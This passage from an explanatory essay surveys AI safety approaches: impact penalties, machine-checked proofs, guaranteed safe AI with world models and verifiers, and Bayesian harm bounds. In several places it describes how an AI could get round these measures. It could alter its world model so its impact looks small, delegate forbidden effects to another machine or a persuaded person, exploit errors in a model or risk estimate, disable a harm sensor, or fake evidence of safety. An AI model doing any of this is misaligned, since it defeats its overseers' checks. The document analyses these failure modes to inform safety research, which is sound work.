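A strict impact limit would forbid large effects that people want, such as a cure for cancer. Even a modest success might attract attention and influence policy, so Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a system may sometimes have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

There are several ways to exempt a chosen effect from a limit on total impact. The simplest is to leave the system's answer out of the impact calculation. This discourages the system from affecting the world in any other way, but the answer itself can still be dangerous.

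A more careful version uses an event that could have happened without the AI. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand shares, and a random process picks one instead if the AI is never switched on. A year later, the AI's owners announce whether the chosen share did better than all the others. The penalty compares only worlds in which they announce success. The random process had a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the best share, so the AI has to make its world resemble one in which the owners were lucky.

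One proposal uses two AIs to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate and Bob calculates the vertical one. Each evaluates its impact only in worlds where the other is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds, so giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact, and each system gives it. Together the coordinates deflect the asteroid, while each system still has a reason to avoid any other effect on the world. The scheme fails if the two can observe each other, because each would then have to act on an assumption it can see is false.

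These arrangements suit tasks where people can specify in advance what result they need, such as two numbers or the name of a share, and receive it through a narrow channel. They help much less when an assistant has to move around, talk to people and respond to what it finds, which is the kind of work people would want from an AGI.

### A penalty that the agent calculates itself

In the grid worlds, the researchers gave their planning agents a perfect model of what would happen after every action. An AGI would have to estimate its impact with its own model of the world, so that model's errors would carry over to the penalty, as they would to a measure of harm.

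Naiff and Goel also warn that the system might change its model so that its actions appear to have little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein consider the reply that a system committed to low impact would aim to keep that commitment in any future version of itself, but they don't find it fully reassuring. The penalty depends on how the system calculates probabilities, and a careless definition might refer to the output of a particular component, which the system could then alter. Naiff and Goel point out that learning could cause trouble even without such manipulation, because a concept of impact that matches human intuition in one model may no longer match it after the model improves.

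A system might also avoid the penalty by delegating. Attainable utility preservation limits how much an agent's own abilities may grow, but Naiff and Goel describe how the agent could build a second machine, or persuade a person, to do what it may not do itself. Relative reachability does not limit new abilities at all, and a sufficiently powerful agent could do great damage while remaining able to reach as many states as before. Delegation would not hide a change from Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, which tracks billions of quantities regardless of who or what changes them. But the experiments in grid worlds and SafeLife tested the measures based on an agent's own abilities, which delegation can defeat.

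## From a safety requirement to a formal statement

Even if people agreed on what a general system must not do, whether as a list, a definition of harm or a limit on impact, someone would have to restate the requirement in a formal language before anyone could prove that the system complies. The restatement would have to be precise enough for a computer to check proofs about it. AI has recently made such proofs much easier to produce, but it has helped less with deciding what to prove.

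### What a machine-checked proof establishes

A machine-checked proof is a chain of small logical steps that a program, the proof checker, confirms one at a time. For software, its conclusion has the form

$$A \text{ and } M \;\Rightarrow\; S.$$

$M$ is a mathematical model of the program, $A$ is a set of assumptions about its surroundings, such as the processor and the permitted inputs, and $S$ is the specification. The checker confirms that $S$ follows from $A$ and $M$. As with the braking car, people have to establish separately that the real machine behaves like $M$, that $A$ is true and that $S$ is what they wanted.

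Language models are well suited to writing these proofs. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a hallucinated step does little harm, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research on guaranteed safe AI, bases a funding call on the same idea, that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI" (quoted in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, 2026).

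That is correct for the step from $A$ and $M$ to $S$. But if an AI also writes the assumptions, the model and the specification, people have to trust it on those or check them some other way. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an engineer at the AI company Anthropic who asked an AI model to formalise a piece of software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say that it doesn't yet show whether the code is correct and that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions.

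### A sorting routine that returns nothing

A programmer wants a routine that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies that no number in the output may be larger than the one after it. A useless routine that ignores its input and returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order.

The programmer can add conditions, but each new version may have its own gap. Here is what could happen with the input 3, 1, 3.

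| What the proof guarantees about the output | An output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| It is in order | (empty) |
| It is in order and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains the same values as the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| It also contains each value as many times as the input does | 1, 3, 3 |

The last version allows only one output for each list of numbers, but a routine that takes a year to finish would still satisfy it. If each number belongs to a customer's record, it also doesn't specify which of two customers with equal numbers comes first.

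Sorting is about as easy to specify as any task, because everyone knows what the right answer looks like and the full requirement fits in one sentence. Even so, the programmer found each gap in the specification only by imagining a bad routine that would satisfy it, and listing harms requires the same work.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, few projects had the resources for proofs of this kind. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small central part of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Its proofs took 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proofs contain 200,000 lines and cover 8,700 lines of C code. That is 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and about 435 lines of code verified per person-year.

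In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that the model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that formal verification no longer requires years of expert effort. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to about 180 million lines, 900 times the figure for seL4.

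The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many random inputs to see whether any crash it. The libraries already had such tests in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that software automatically converted each test into a formal specification. Claude then had to prove that no input could make the test fail. People didn't have to work out a separate specification for each library, because "does not crash" means the same thing for all of them.

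EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* describes proofs that the compiled program exits normally for each of 239 entry points (the places where a test passes data into a library). It does not crash, misuse memory or fail an assertion, a check that the programmers wrote into the code. The proofs cover every input under 64 MB, in a modelled environment with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

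The guarantee is much stronger than any that testing could provide. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them. OpenNET reports that, as part of this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs cover only test programs that run in a single thread, so they do not apply to an application that calls the same library in some other way or from several threads at once. They do not apply to a phone or laptop with a different type of processor either, because it runs different compiled code. The no-crash property also does not require correct results. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file could satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting.

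For this reason, the 20 person-years of work on seL4 produced a different kind of result. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the seL4 proofs show that the compiled kernel behaves correctly, that it enforces its access rules, and that information does not leak between programs that should be separate. People had to state what the kernel should do, and "does not crash" would have been only a small part of that.

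AI can also prove stronger properties when someone has already written down what counts as correct. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a method of compressing data, conforms to the published standard for the format. Many programs have no such standard. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents study CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Python has a reference manual, but it gives little detail about unusual cases, and in practice CPython's behavior defines the language. So the agents copied CPython's functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved theorems about the copies. They produced 613,318 lines of Lean and 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways for ordinary Python code to crash CPython or corrupt its memory. But where the manual doesn't specify the correct behavior,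 people still have to decide whether a surprising result is a bug.

### When a true statement forbids nothing

A safety rule can be true simply because the situation it covers never arises. *LASA* (2025) gives the standard example, the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant, which holds in a system where nobody ever makes a request. Similarly, "the agent never moves money without approval" is easy to prove if the model of the agent leaves out its payment tool.

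Engineers call such a result vacuous and have had ways to detect it since 2001. The test described in *LASA* replaces part of the rule with "true" and then with "false". If the verdict is the same both times, that part made no difference. For example, replacing "a grant eventually follows" with "true" gives a rule that can never fail, and replacing it with "false" gives the rule "there are no requests". Both versions hold in a system without requests, so the original result was vacuous. In a system that receives requests, the second version fails, so the part about grants matters. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial verification tools now run such checks routinely, but the software that surrounds AI agents has no equivalent.

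Careful translation can also produce vacuous rules. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 formal clauses that people had written from plain sentences about who may access what. Twelve of them covered no possible request. One sentence restricted "Registered Private Receivers", and all three people who formalised it translated it faithfully. But none of the system's 16 private receivers was registered, so each clause restricted nobody. All of these clauses passed the existing check because it tested only whether a clause wrongly blocked a permitted request, and a clause that blocks nothing can't fail that test.

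Contradictory assumptions are worse, because anything follows from them. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes an AI system that formalised a statement about the zeros of certain functions. As a check, the formal version was translated back into ordinary language, and the translation was judged faithful. A later review of the proof found that two of the assumptions could not both be true. The project now also replaces the conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, it never depended on the conclusion, and the assumptions are probably contradictory.

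These checks take little effort, and anyone proving a safety claim about an AI system should run them. They detect rules that exclude nothing, but they can miss a rule that excludes too little.

### Proofs that miss the requirement

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI-written programs with valid proofs fall short in these ways. They used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. In an "ensures" clause, a Dafny programmer can state what must be true of the result of a piece of code, and the verifier tries to prove it. Without such a clause, the verifier still makes some basic checks, including that the code finishes, but it has no stated claim about the result to prove.

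They first used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of generating verified code on three sets of programming problems. The model wrote ten programs for each of the 164 short problems in HumanEval, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any "ensures" clause, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a condition defined in the separate specification. On the two harder sets, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted programs had a clause of this second kind.

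The 1.9% is easy to misread because, as Vempaty and colleagues stress, a clause need not refer to the separate specification to be meaningful, and may be trivial even if it does. The earlier method also didn't call for promises about results. Its example prompt used test cases, which the program checks when it runs and the verifier assumes without proof. Most of the programs were right, as shown by the standard tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed. A reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would have wrongly credited the proofs.

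Their second experiment is more informative about what is hard. They built their own system, in which seven AI agents divide up the work. The system rejects any component whose promise does not refer to the specification. They then ran the finished programs on tests the system had not been given.

| Set of problems | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified programs that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
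| MBPP-Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode part | 6,870 | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

At least one in nine of these programs gave a wrong answer or otherwise failed, even though they had proofs about their results. Vempaty and colleagues do not attribute every failure to a bad specification, because an error in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to the final language would look the same. Their example of a bad specification is for a routine that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a routine that always returns 0 passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

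Specifications were checked directly for the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and had also passed the tests. Each specification was turned into a small program that had to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Only 535, or 41%, passed this and the benchmark's other checks. So even when the code was right, the formal statement usually did not match the task closely enough.

The same problem appears when the formal language describes a situation instead of a program. In 2024, Zuo and colleagues published *Planetarium*, a benchmark for translating ordinary descriptions of planning problems, such as how to rearrange toy blocks, into a language that planning programs can read. Of the translations by OpenAI's GPT-4o, 96.1% were grammatical and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8% meant the same as the original. A planner would therefore have accepted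 most of the wrong translations and produced a correct plan for a different problem from the one described. GPT-4o is two and a half years old and current models are far more capable, so these results don't show how often current models make such errors.

Both benchmarks could detect such errors because they came with correct answers. Programming contests supply sets of right and wrong outputs, and *Planetarium* compares each translation with a correct one. Someone formalising "harmful" could also collect examples and check whether the definition agrees with people's judgements of them. This would be worth doing because it would probably expose many weak definitions. But a definition that passed could still be wrong about cases outside the sample, especially kinds of harm that nobody had thought to include.

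### Bugs in verified systems

Even with a good specification, a verified system can still fail if the proof's assumptions or its model of the system are wrong. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, programs spread over several computers, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Most occurred where verified code met the unverified code around it, for instance because the network or the file system did not behave as the proof assumed. They found no errors in the protocols that the proofs covered.

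The problem has persisted since then. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is very optimistic about the field and says that AI has made it mainstream, but is not much reassured to hear that a system is formally verified, because people use the phrase to mean many different things.

There are two ways to bring the model closer to the program. The Anthropic project worked on the compiled instructions that a processor executes, so its proofs depend on the model of the processor and operating system but not on the compiler, the program that turns source code into those instructions. Andrews and Zhang worked from source code, and had their agents test each Lean copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything. If 30,000 random inputs showed no difference, then by the $3/n$ rule the two could still give different results on up to about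 one input in 10,000. The proof about the Lean copy is exact, but the evidence that it applies to the Python program is only as strong as these tests.

### What can be verified around an AI system

Much of what surrounds an AI model is ordinary software, and the new methods could help a lot with it. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* describes Keystone, an ARIA-funded project to build software with machine-checked guarantees for serving language models. This software handles requests from many customers on the same chips. A flaw could let one customer see another's data, or let an attacker shut down a service that businesses and governments rely on. Engineers can precisely state the requirement that no customer's request affects what another customer receives, at least if they leave out small differences in timing.

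*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It gives two reasons that apply directly to general systems: people may be unable to monitor everything an agent does, and the agent might look for weaknesses in the software that confines it. If the model of the software is right, a proof that the software has no weakness of a certain kind holds however clever the agent is. The agenda also says that verification can secure large parts of this infrastructure but cannot eliminate all risks. For example, software that perfectly separates customers from one another would still deliver a harmful answer to a customer who asked for it.

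Sceptics doubt that the method will reach much further. *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, observes that no drone today comes with a proof that it cannot crash or cause harm. The post argues that such a proof would be worth so much money that, if one were remotely practical, we should be able to name several examples. They are missing partly because proofs used to be too expensive, and the 123 libraries show how quickly that can change. A year earlier, one could have made the same argument about everyday software libraries. But the libraries became practical to verify because "does not crash" has an exact meaning for a program. Whether a drone causes harm depends on wind, batteries, birds and the people below, and making proofs cheaper does not give us a model of those.

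### "No memory error" and "no harmful effect"

Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, states the basic difficulty: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". TLA+, a language for specifying systems, describes a system's behaviour as a sequence of states. A rule can require something to be true in every state, in the next state or eventually. This suits traffic lights, where the rule might be that two lights are never green at once.

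Harm and impact, as defined earlier, usually depend on two sequences, the actual one and an alternative. Comparing them is awkward to express in a language whose rules apply to one sequence at a time, but engineers have already proved comparisons of this type. To show that seL4 does not leak information, they proved that changing one program's secrets would make no observable difference to another program that should not learn them. The main obstacle is that a comparison for harm involves events in the outside world, whereas both sequences in the seL4 proof take place inside a computer, and the kernel's code determines how it behaves in each.

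The absence of memory errors needs no such comparison. Let $U_t(x)$ be the set of memory addresses that a program uses at step $t$ when it runs on input $x$, and let $O_t(x)$ be the set that it is entitled to use at that moment. Leaving out some technical detail, the program has no memory error if

$$U_t(x) \subseteq O_t(x) \quad \text{for every permitted input } x \text{ and every step } t.$$

Every symbol refers to something inside the machine. The instructions determine which addresses the program uses, and the memory allocation rules determine which ones it may use. Two engineers who disagreed about a particular case could settle it by checking the instructions and the rules.

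To express "no harmful effect", $U_t(x)$ would have to be the set of everything the system's actions bring about, and $O_t(x)$ the set of everything people would accept. Nobody has an exact definition of either set for a system that can act in any field. A program correctly proved to have no memory errors could still email a hospital's patient records to a stranger, because it could do so using only the memory it is entitled to.

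## Predicting the effects of actions with a world model

A proof about a computer's memory only has to model the computer, but an email can cause harm through the people who read it. To prove that sending an email is safe, a verifier needs a world model that includes those people and what they might do next. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building such models and letting an AI system act only after a verifier has checked its output against one. They call this family of approaches "guaranteed safe AI".

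### How the guarantee works

An AI system proposes a policy $\pi$, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The world model $M$ gives the possible results of each action in each state. The safety specification defines which results are unacceptable. The verifier then tries to establish that

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \pi, M) \le b.$$

If the model is right, the chance of breaking the specification is at most $b$. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, ideally by collective deliberation.

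The best result is a proof that the chance is zero. Failing that, the verifier can prove a small upper bound on it, or calculate an estimate that approaches a true bound as the verifier uses more computing power. In each case, the system's output reaches the world only if the verifier approves it, so nobody has to understand how the system works inside.

Only some uncertainties come with probabilities. A forecaster can give a 30% chance of rain, but nobody has a comparable figure for what a particular stranger will do after reading an email. Where there is no probability, the model can list a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them. The definition also requires the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification, which is very demanding for a general system.

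Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The intuitions of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against models that people made | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard tests |
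| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking some concepts to the world | Automated search for failures, using only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts that AI wrote and people audited | The same search, using internal states as well |
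| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting where trouble is most likely |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered at any time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the chance of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

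They think only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 are strong enough for their purpose. The highest level of world model is no model at all. This works for a rule such as "no answer is longer than 100 words", which can hold whatever the world is like, but a rule about harm needs a model. Developers can also combine levels, such as a rigorous model of a machine's sensors with a looser model of the people around it.

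The paper's eight example applications differ greatly in difficulty. One is translating a program into another language so that the new program does the same as the old one and avoids certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do, and AI systems already prove comparable properties of software. Another is a "climate agent" whose geoengineering plans provably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. This would need an accurate model of the climate and of everything living in it.

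Writing down a world model helps even when the model is imperfect, because a regulator can read and challenge its assumptions. Countries that distrust one another could also check the same proof, much as some nuclear treaties have depended on each side being able to verify the other's actions.

### The argument that nothing less than proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and argue that provable safety is the only path to a controllable AGI. They assume that some AGIs will be hostile, or will work for hostile people, and that these AGIs will find any weakness that exists. Such an AGI could fake evidence that it is safe, but however intelligent it was, it could not prove a false theorem or do anything provably impossible. Proofs are also easy to check, and they mention one checker that is only 300 lines long. They would therefore let AI write programs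 and the proofs about them, while people controlled the proof checker and, with AI's help, the specification.

Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a terrorist group that uses an AGI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. In the world they propose, proofs would block the attack at every stage. The design software would reject any design that it could not prove safe for humans. Chips in data centres would run only certified programs, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would operate without a proof of safety. Secure hardware in each device would check the proof before the device acted, an arrangement they call a "provable contract". If someone tampered with the hardware, it would erase its cryptographic keys. Dalrymple and colleagues include a narrower version, synthesisers "that provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", among the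 tasks they consider easiest.

The claim that there is no other path relies on Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way. This is correct in principle for a completely described computer. The inference is weaker for a machine in the world, because the axioms leave things out. If they don't mention that a laboratory locks its doors, nobody can prove from them that burglars can't get in, even if the doors are always locked. A missing proof shows only that a violation occurs in *some* world that fits the axioms, which may not be ours. Even a proved property may fail in our world, because the proof covers only worlds that fit the axioms, and ours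 may not.

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought that the hard steps were writing programs that meet a specification and proving that they do. In a comment on *limitations on formal verification for ai safety*, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since become good enough to verify 123 software libraries in one project. This part of the plan has gone well, but building world models has not become easier to the same extent.

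### A one-in-a-million bound with a 1% doubt

Suppose a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, given the model. The engineers are 99% sure that the model is accurate enough for this bound to apply. In the remaining 1% of cases the model is badly wrong, and for all anyone knows harm is certain. The overall bound is then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le 0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.010001.$$

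This is about 1%, or ten thousand times the bound that the verifier proved. Even if the verifier proved a bound of one in a billion, the overall bound would still be about 1%, because nearly all of it comes from doubt about the model.

A wrong model does not always lead to harm. If it did so in only one in a thousand cases, the overall bound would be about 11 in a million. But engineers would need a reason to believe the one-in-a-thousand figure, and they can't get one from a model that is wrong. Without such a reason, they would have to be about 99.9999% sure of their model to get an overall bound of two in a million.

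Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a plan with many steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most $e$ at each of $n$ steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If $e$ is one in 10,000, this is 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000 steps, which an agent acting once a second completes in under three hours. One way to limit this drop is to approve a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitors with a backup system, like those Platzer describes. These help only with errors that become visible in time.

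### What the model would have to contain

The most ambitious way to get a trustworthy world model is to derive it from physics. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), objects that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that today's theories seem to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can forbid the system to operate outside them. But they concede that even perfect physics would not be enough, which is probably the main difficulty. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure because they cannot deduce them from physical laws.

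Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) describes how far biologists were from simulating a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell, which has two billion atoms and is much simpler than a human cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a new virus might affect it for years. Even if human cells were as simple as the minimal cell, simulating one body for one year would require about $10^{18}$ times as much simulated cell time. Taking the necessary measurements would be just as hard. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

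From trials and experience, doctors know a great deal about which substances are poisonous, without having to simulate patients atom by atom. A verifier can use risk estimates based on this knowledge, but the resulting bound is only as reliable as the evidence behind them, and there may be very little evidence about a virus that has never existed.

When a system acts by producing text, predicting its effects requires modelling human psychology, which is harder still. Dickson considers a verifier that has to decide whether a chatbot's answer could spread disinformation. The user might post the answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to someone on another continent, so the modeller cannot know whose minds to model. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, and note that such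 a model would itself be an AGI.

Long-term effects depend on choices that people have not made yet and on technologies that nobody has invented. A powerful system would also change the world that its model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they say that safety researchers should assume it will. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to these cars, which would invalidate a model built from the drivers' earlier behaviour. Similarly, a model of a financial market built from years of trading between people might stop working soon after an AGI started to trade.

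A system that searches for the best plan can exploit errors in the world model, just as it can exploit gaps in a list of forbidden actions. If the model wrongly predicts that the highest-scoring plan is safe, the system will pick that plan every time, even if the model is right about 99% of ordinary plans.

### Objections and replies

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. The engineers of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, used formal verification to guarantee that faults in the design of its landing software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Eliminating all of that risk would reduce a 50% failure rate only to about 40%. Engineers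 can estimate the remaining risks, but he argues that nobody should call such an estimate a guarantee.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where researchers drafted the guaranteed safe AI paper, and they offered him co-authorship. He later gave a talk arguing that formal verification is overrated because the weights of large neural networks are too complex to verify, reality is complicated and partly unknown, and AI limited to serving as a tool would be unstable and uncompetitive. He has also complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He seems to have a point, since the examples range from code translation to the climate agent.

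Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism in the original paper. They reply first that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a doubtful model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. Their second reply is that an AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and if it could do that, accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because a system has to predict only the results that its plan relies on. An arsonist can reliably start a forest fire without being able to predict which houses will burn. Their third reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and theirs at least states them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

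Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, later published a longer reply to the critics. She argues that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. Her main tool is over-approximation, which means using a model that allows everything that can happen and usually some things that can't. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature.

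This works well for some machines, such as a robot arm that takes 0.4 seconds to stop. A designer can assume only that nobody in the factory moves faster than 5 metres per second, which is easier than predicting where each worker will walk. A worker can then cover at most 2 metres while the arm is stopping. If the arm starts to stop whenever anyone comes within 2 metres of its reach, it will be still before they can touch it. However, the arm also stops for many people who would never have come closer.

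Almost any sentence from a chatbot could lead some reader to do something terrible, so a model that allows every possible reaction will make the verifier reject every answer. To get any answers approved, the designer has to exclude some reactions, and knowing which ones are safe to exclude requires knowledge of psychology. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Another researcher asked Ammann how anyone would construct one for human psychology, and what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if people used AI only for tasks they could formally verify. Guaranteed safe AI needs good answers to both questions before it can cover a general assistant.

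The other main reply is to choose narrower tasks. Dickson had objected that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating the human body. Omohundro answered that he and Tegmark had never proposed to judge sequences automatically. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to refuse all others. The verifier then doesn't need to model biology, because it only compares a string of letters with a list. The designers still have to prevent tampering.

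This version avoids most of Dickson's objection, but it is more modest than the proposals in the two papers. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that design software would need a proof that a design was safe for humans. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a "bioengineering agent" that can verify that a given sequence's risk of harmful use is below a set bound. With a list, the proof covers only the machine, and the board has to judge the biology. A scientist who designs a new sequence has to wait for the board, even if an AGI could design thousands of useful ones in a day.

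Ammann concludes that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, though she does not claim that it is certain to succeed or that it would deal with every risk from AI. Nothing in the critics' arguments rules out her conclusion for tasks like the robot arm.

### When nobody knows which model is right

Over-approximation handles uncertainty by allowing for many outcomes. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues instead consider many complete theories of the world, without knowing which is true. Each theory starts with a prior probability. As data come in, Bayes's rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. Each theory also gives a probability that any proposed action will cause harm.

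Averaging these predictions can badly underestimate the risk. Suppose ten experts are equally credible and exactly one of them is right. If nine see no danger and the tenth sees a 90% chance of harm, the average is 9%, which is far too low if the tenth is right. The highest estimate can't be below the correct one, so it is a safe upper bound. However, some far-fetched theory will predict disaster from almost any action, so Bengio and colleagues take the most pessimistic prediction among the theories that remain plausible.

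The method ranks theories from most to least probable. It treats a theory as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example with five theories.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Fraction of the total so far | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1% |
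| B | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1% |
| C | 0.09 | 0.09 | 20% |
| D | 0.009 | 0.009 | 90% |
| E | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100% |

The average prediction, weighted by probability, is about 3%. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the rule keeps A, B and C, and the bound is 20%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, it also keeps D, and the bound rises to 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true chance of harm is at or below this bound at every moment, with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided that

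$$\alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory}),$$

where $P(\text{true theory})$ is the prior probability of the true theory. The proof uses the fact that data produced by the true theory rarely count heavily against it. The chance that its probability *ever* falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. As long as it stays above that level, it is also above $\alpha$, so the rule keeps it. The most pessimistic of the kept theories then predicts at least as much harm as the true one.

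The condition on $\alpha$ is hard to satisfy without extreme caution. In the example, 90% confidence with $\alpha = 0.05$ requires the true theory to have a prior above 50%. With $\alpha = 0.005$, a prior above 5% is enough, but then theory D determines the bound. The less anyone knows at the start, the smaller $\alpha$ has to be, and the more likely an improbable theory is to block a harmless action.

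Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from an unchanging source. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem does not specify how much data is enough, and they consider the independence assumption unrealistic because an agent that learns and acts keeps changing the data it receives.

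Both results assume that the true theory is on the list from the beginning, with a prior above zero, and that the list is countable. They also assume that someone can calculate the probabilities, which is usually far too much work to do exactly. The first assumption brings back the earlier problem, because if there is a 1% chance that none of the theories is true, that 1% has to be added to the overall bound, however carefully the system weighs the theories. Bengio and colleagues hope to relax this requirement by using partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong, but they list this as an open problem.

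They tested the method in a small game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and the game "explodes" if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. The rewards depend on one of 1,024 hidden patterns, all equally likely at the start. The agent knows the list of patterns, so the true theory is certain to be on it.

Over 10,000 games for each setting, a small $\alpha$ led to few explosions, but the guard rejected almost every action and the agent earned little. A large $\alpha$ let through many dangerous actions. With values in between, the method performed about as well as simple averaging. The theorem's condition would require an $\alpha$ below about one in 10,000 for 90% confidence in this game, which is well into the cautious range. So even when the assumptions hold, getting the guarantee can mean giving up most of the system's usefulness.

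The choice of risk threshold matters too. Even when a guard in the experiment had access to the true theory, most games could still end in an explosion if it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of causing one. If every action carried the full 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93%.

The method can still guard against one kind of deception, in which a system switches off the sensor that records harm. Before the system does this, the data can't distinguish the theory "this signal shows harm" from "this signal shows recorded harm", so a rule with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If the former theory counts tampering as harmful, the guard can block the first attempt. Bengio and colleagues don't yet have a comparable defence against an agent that learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate itself, which they also list as an open problem.

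### The Safeguarded AI programme

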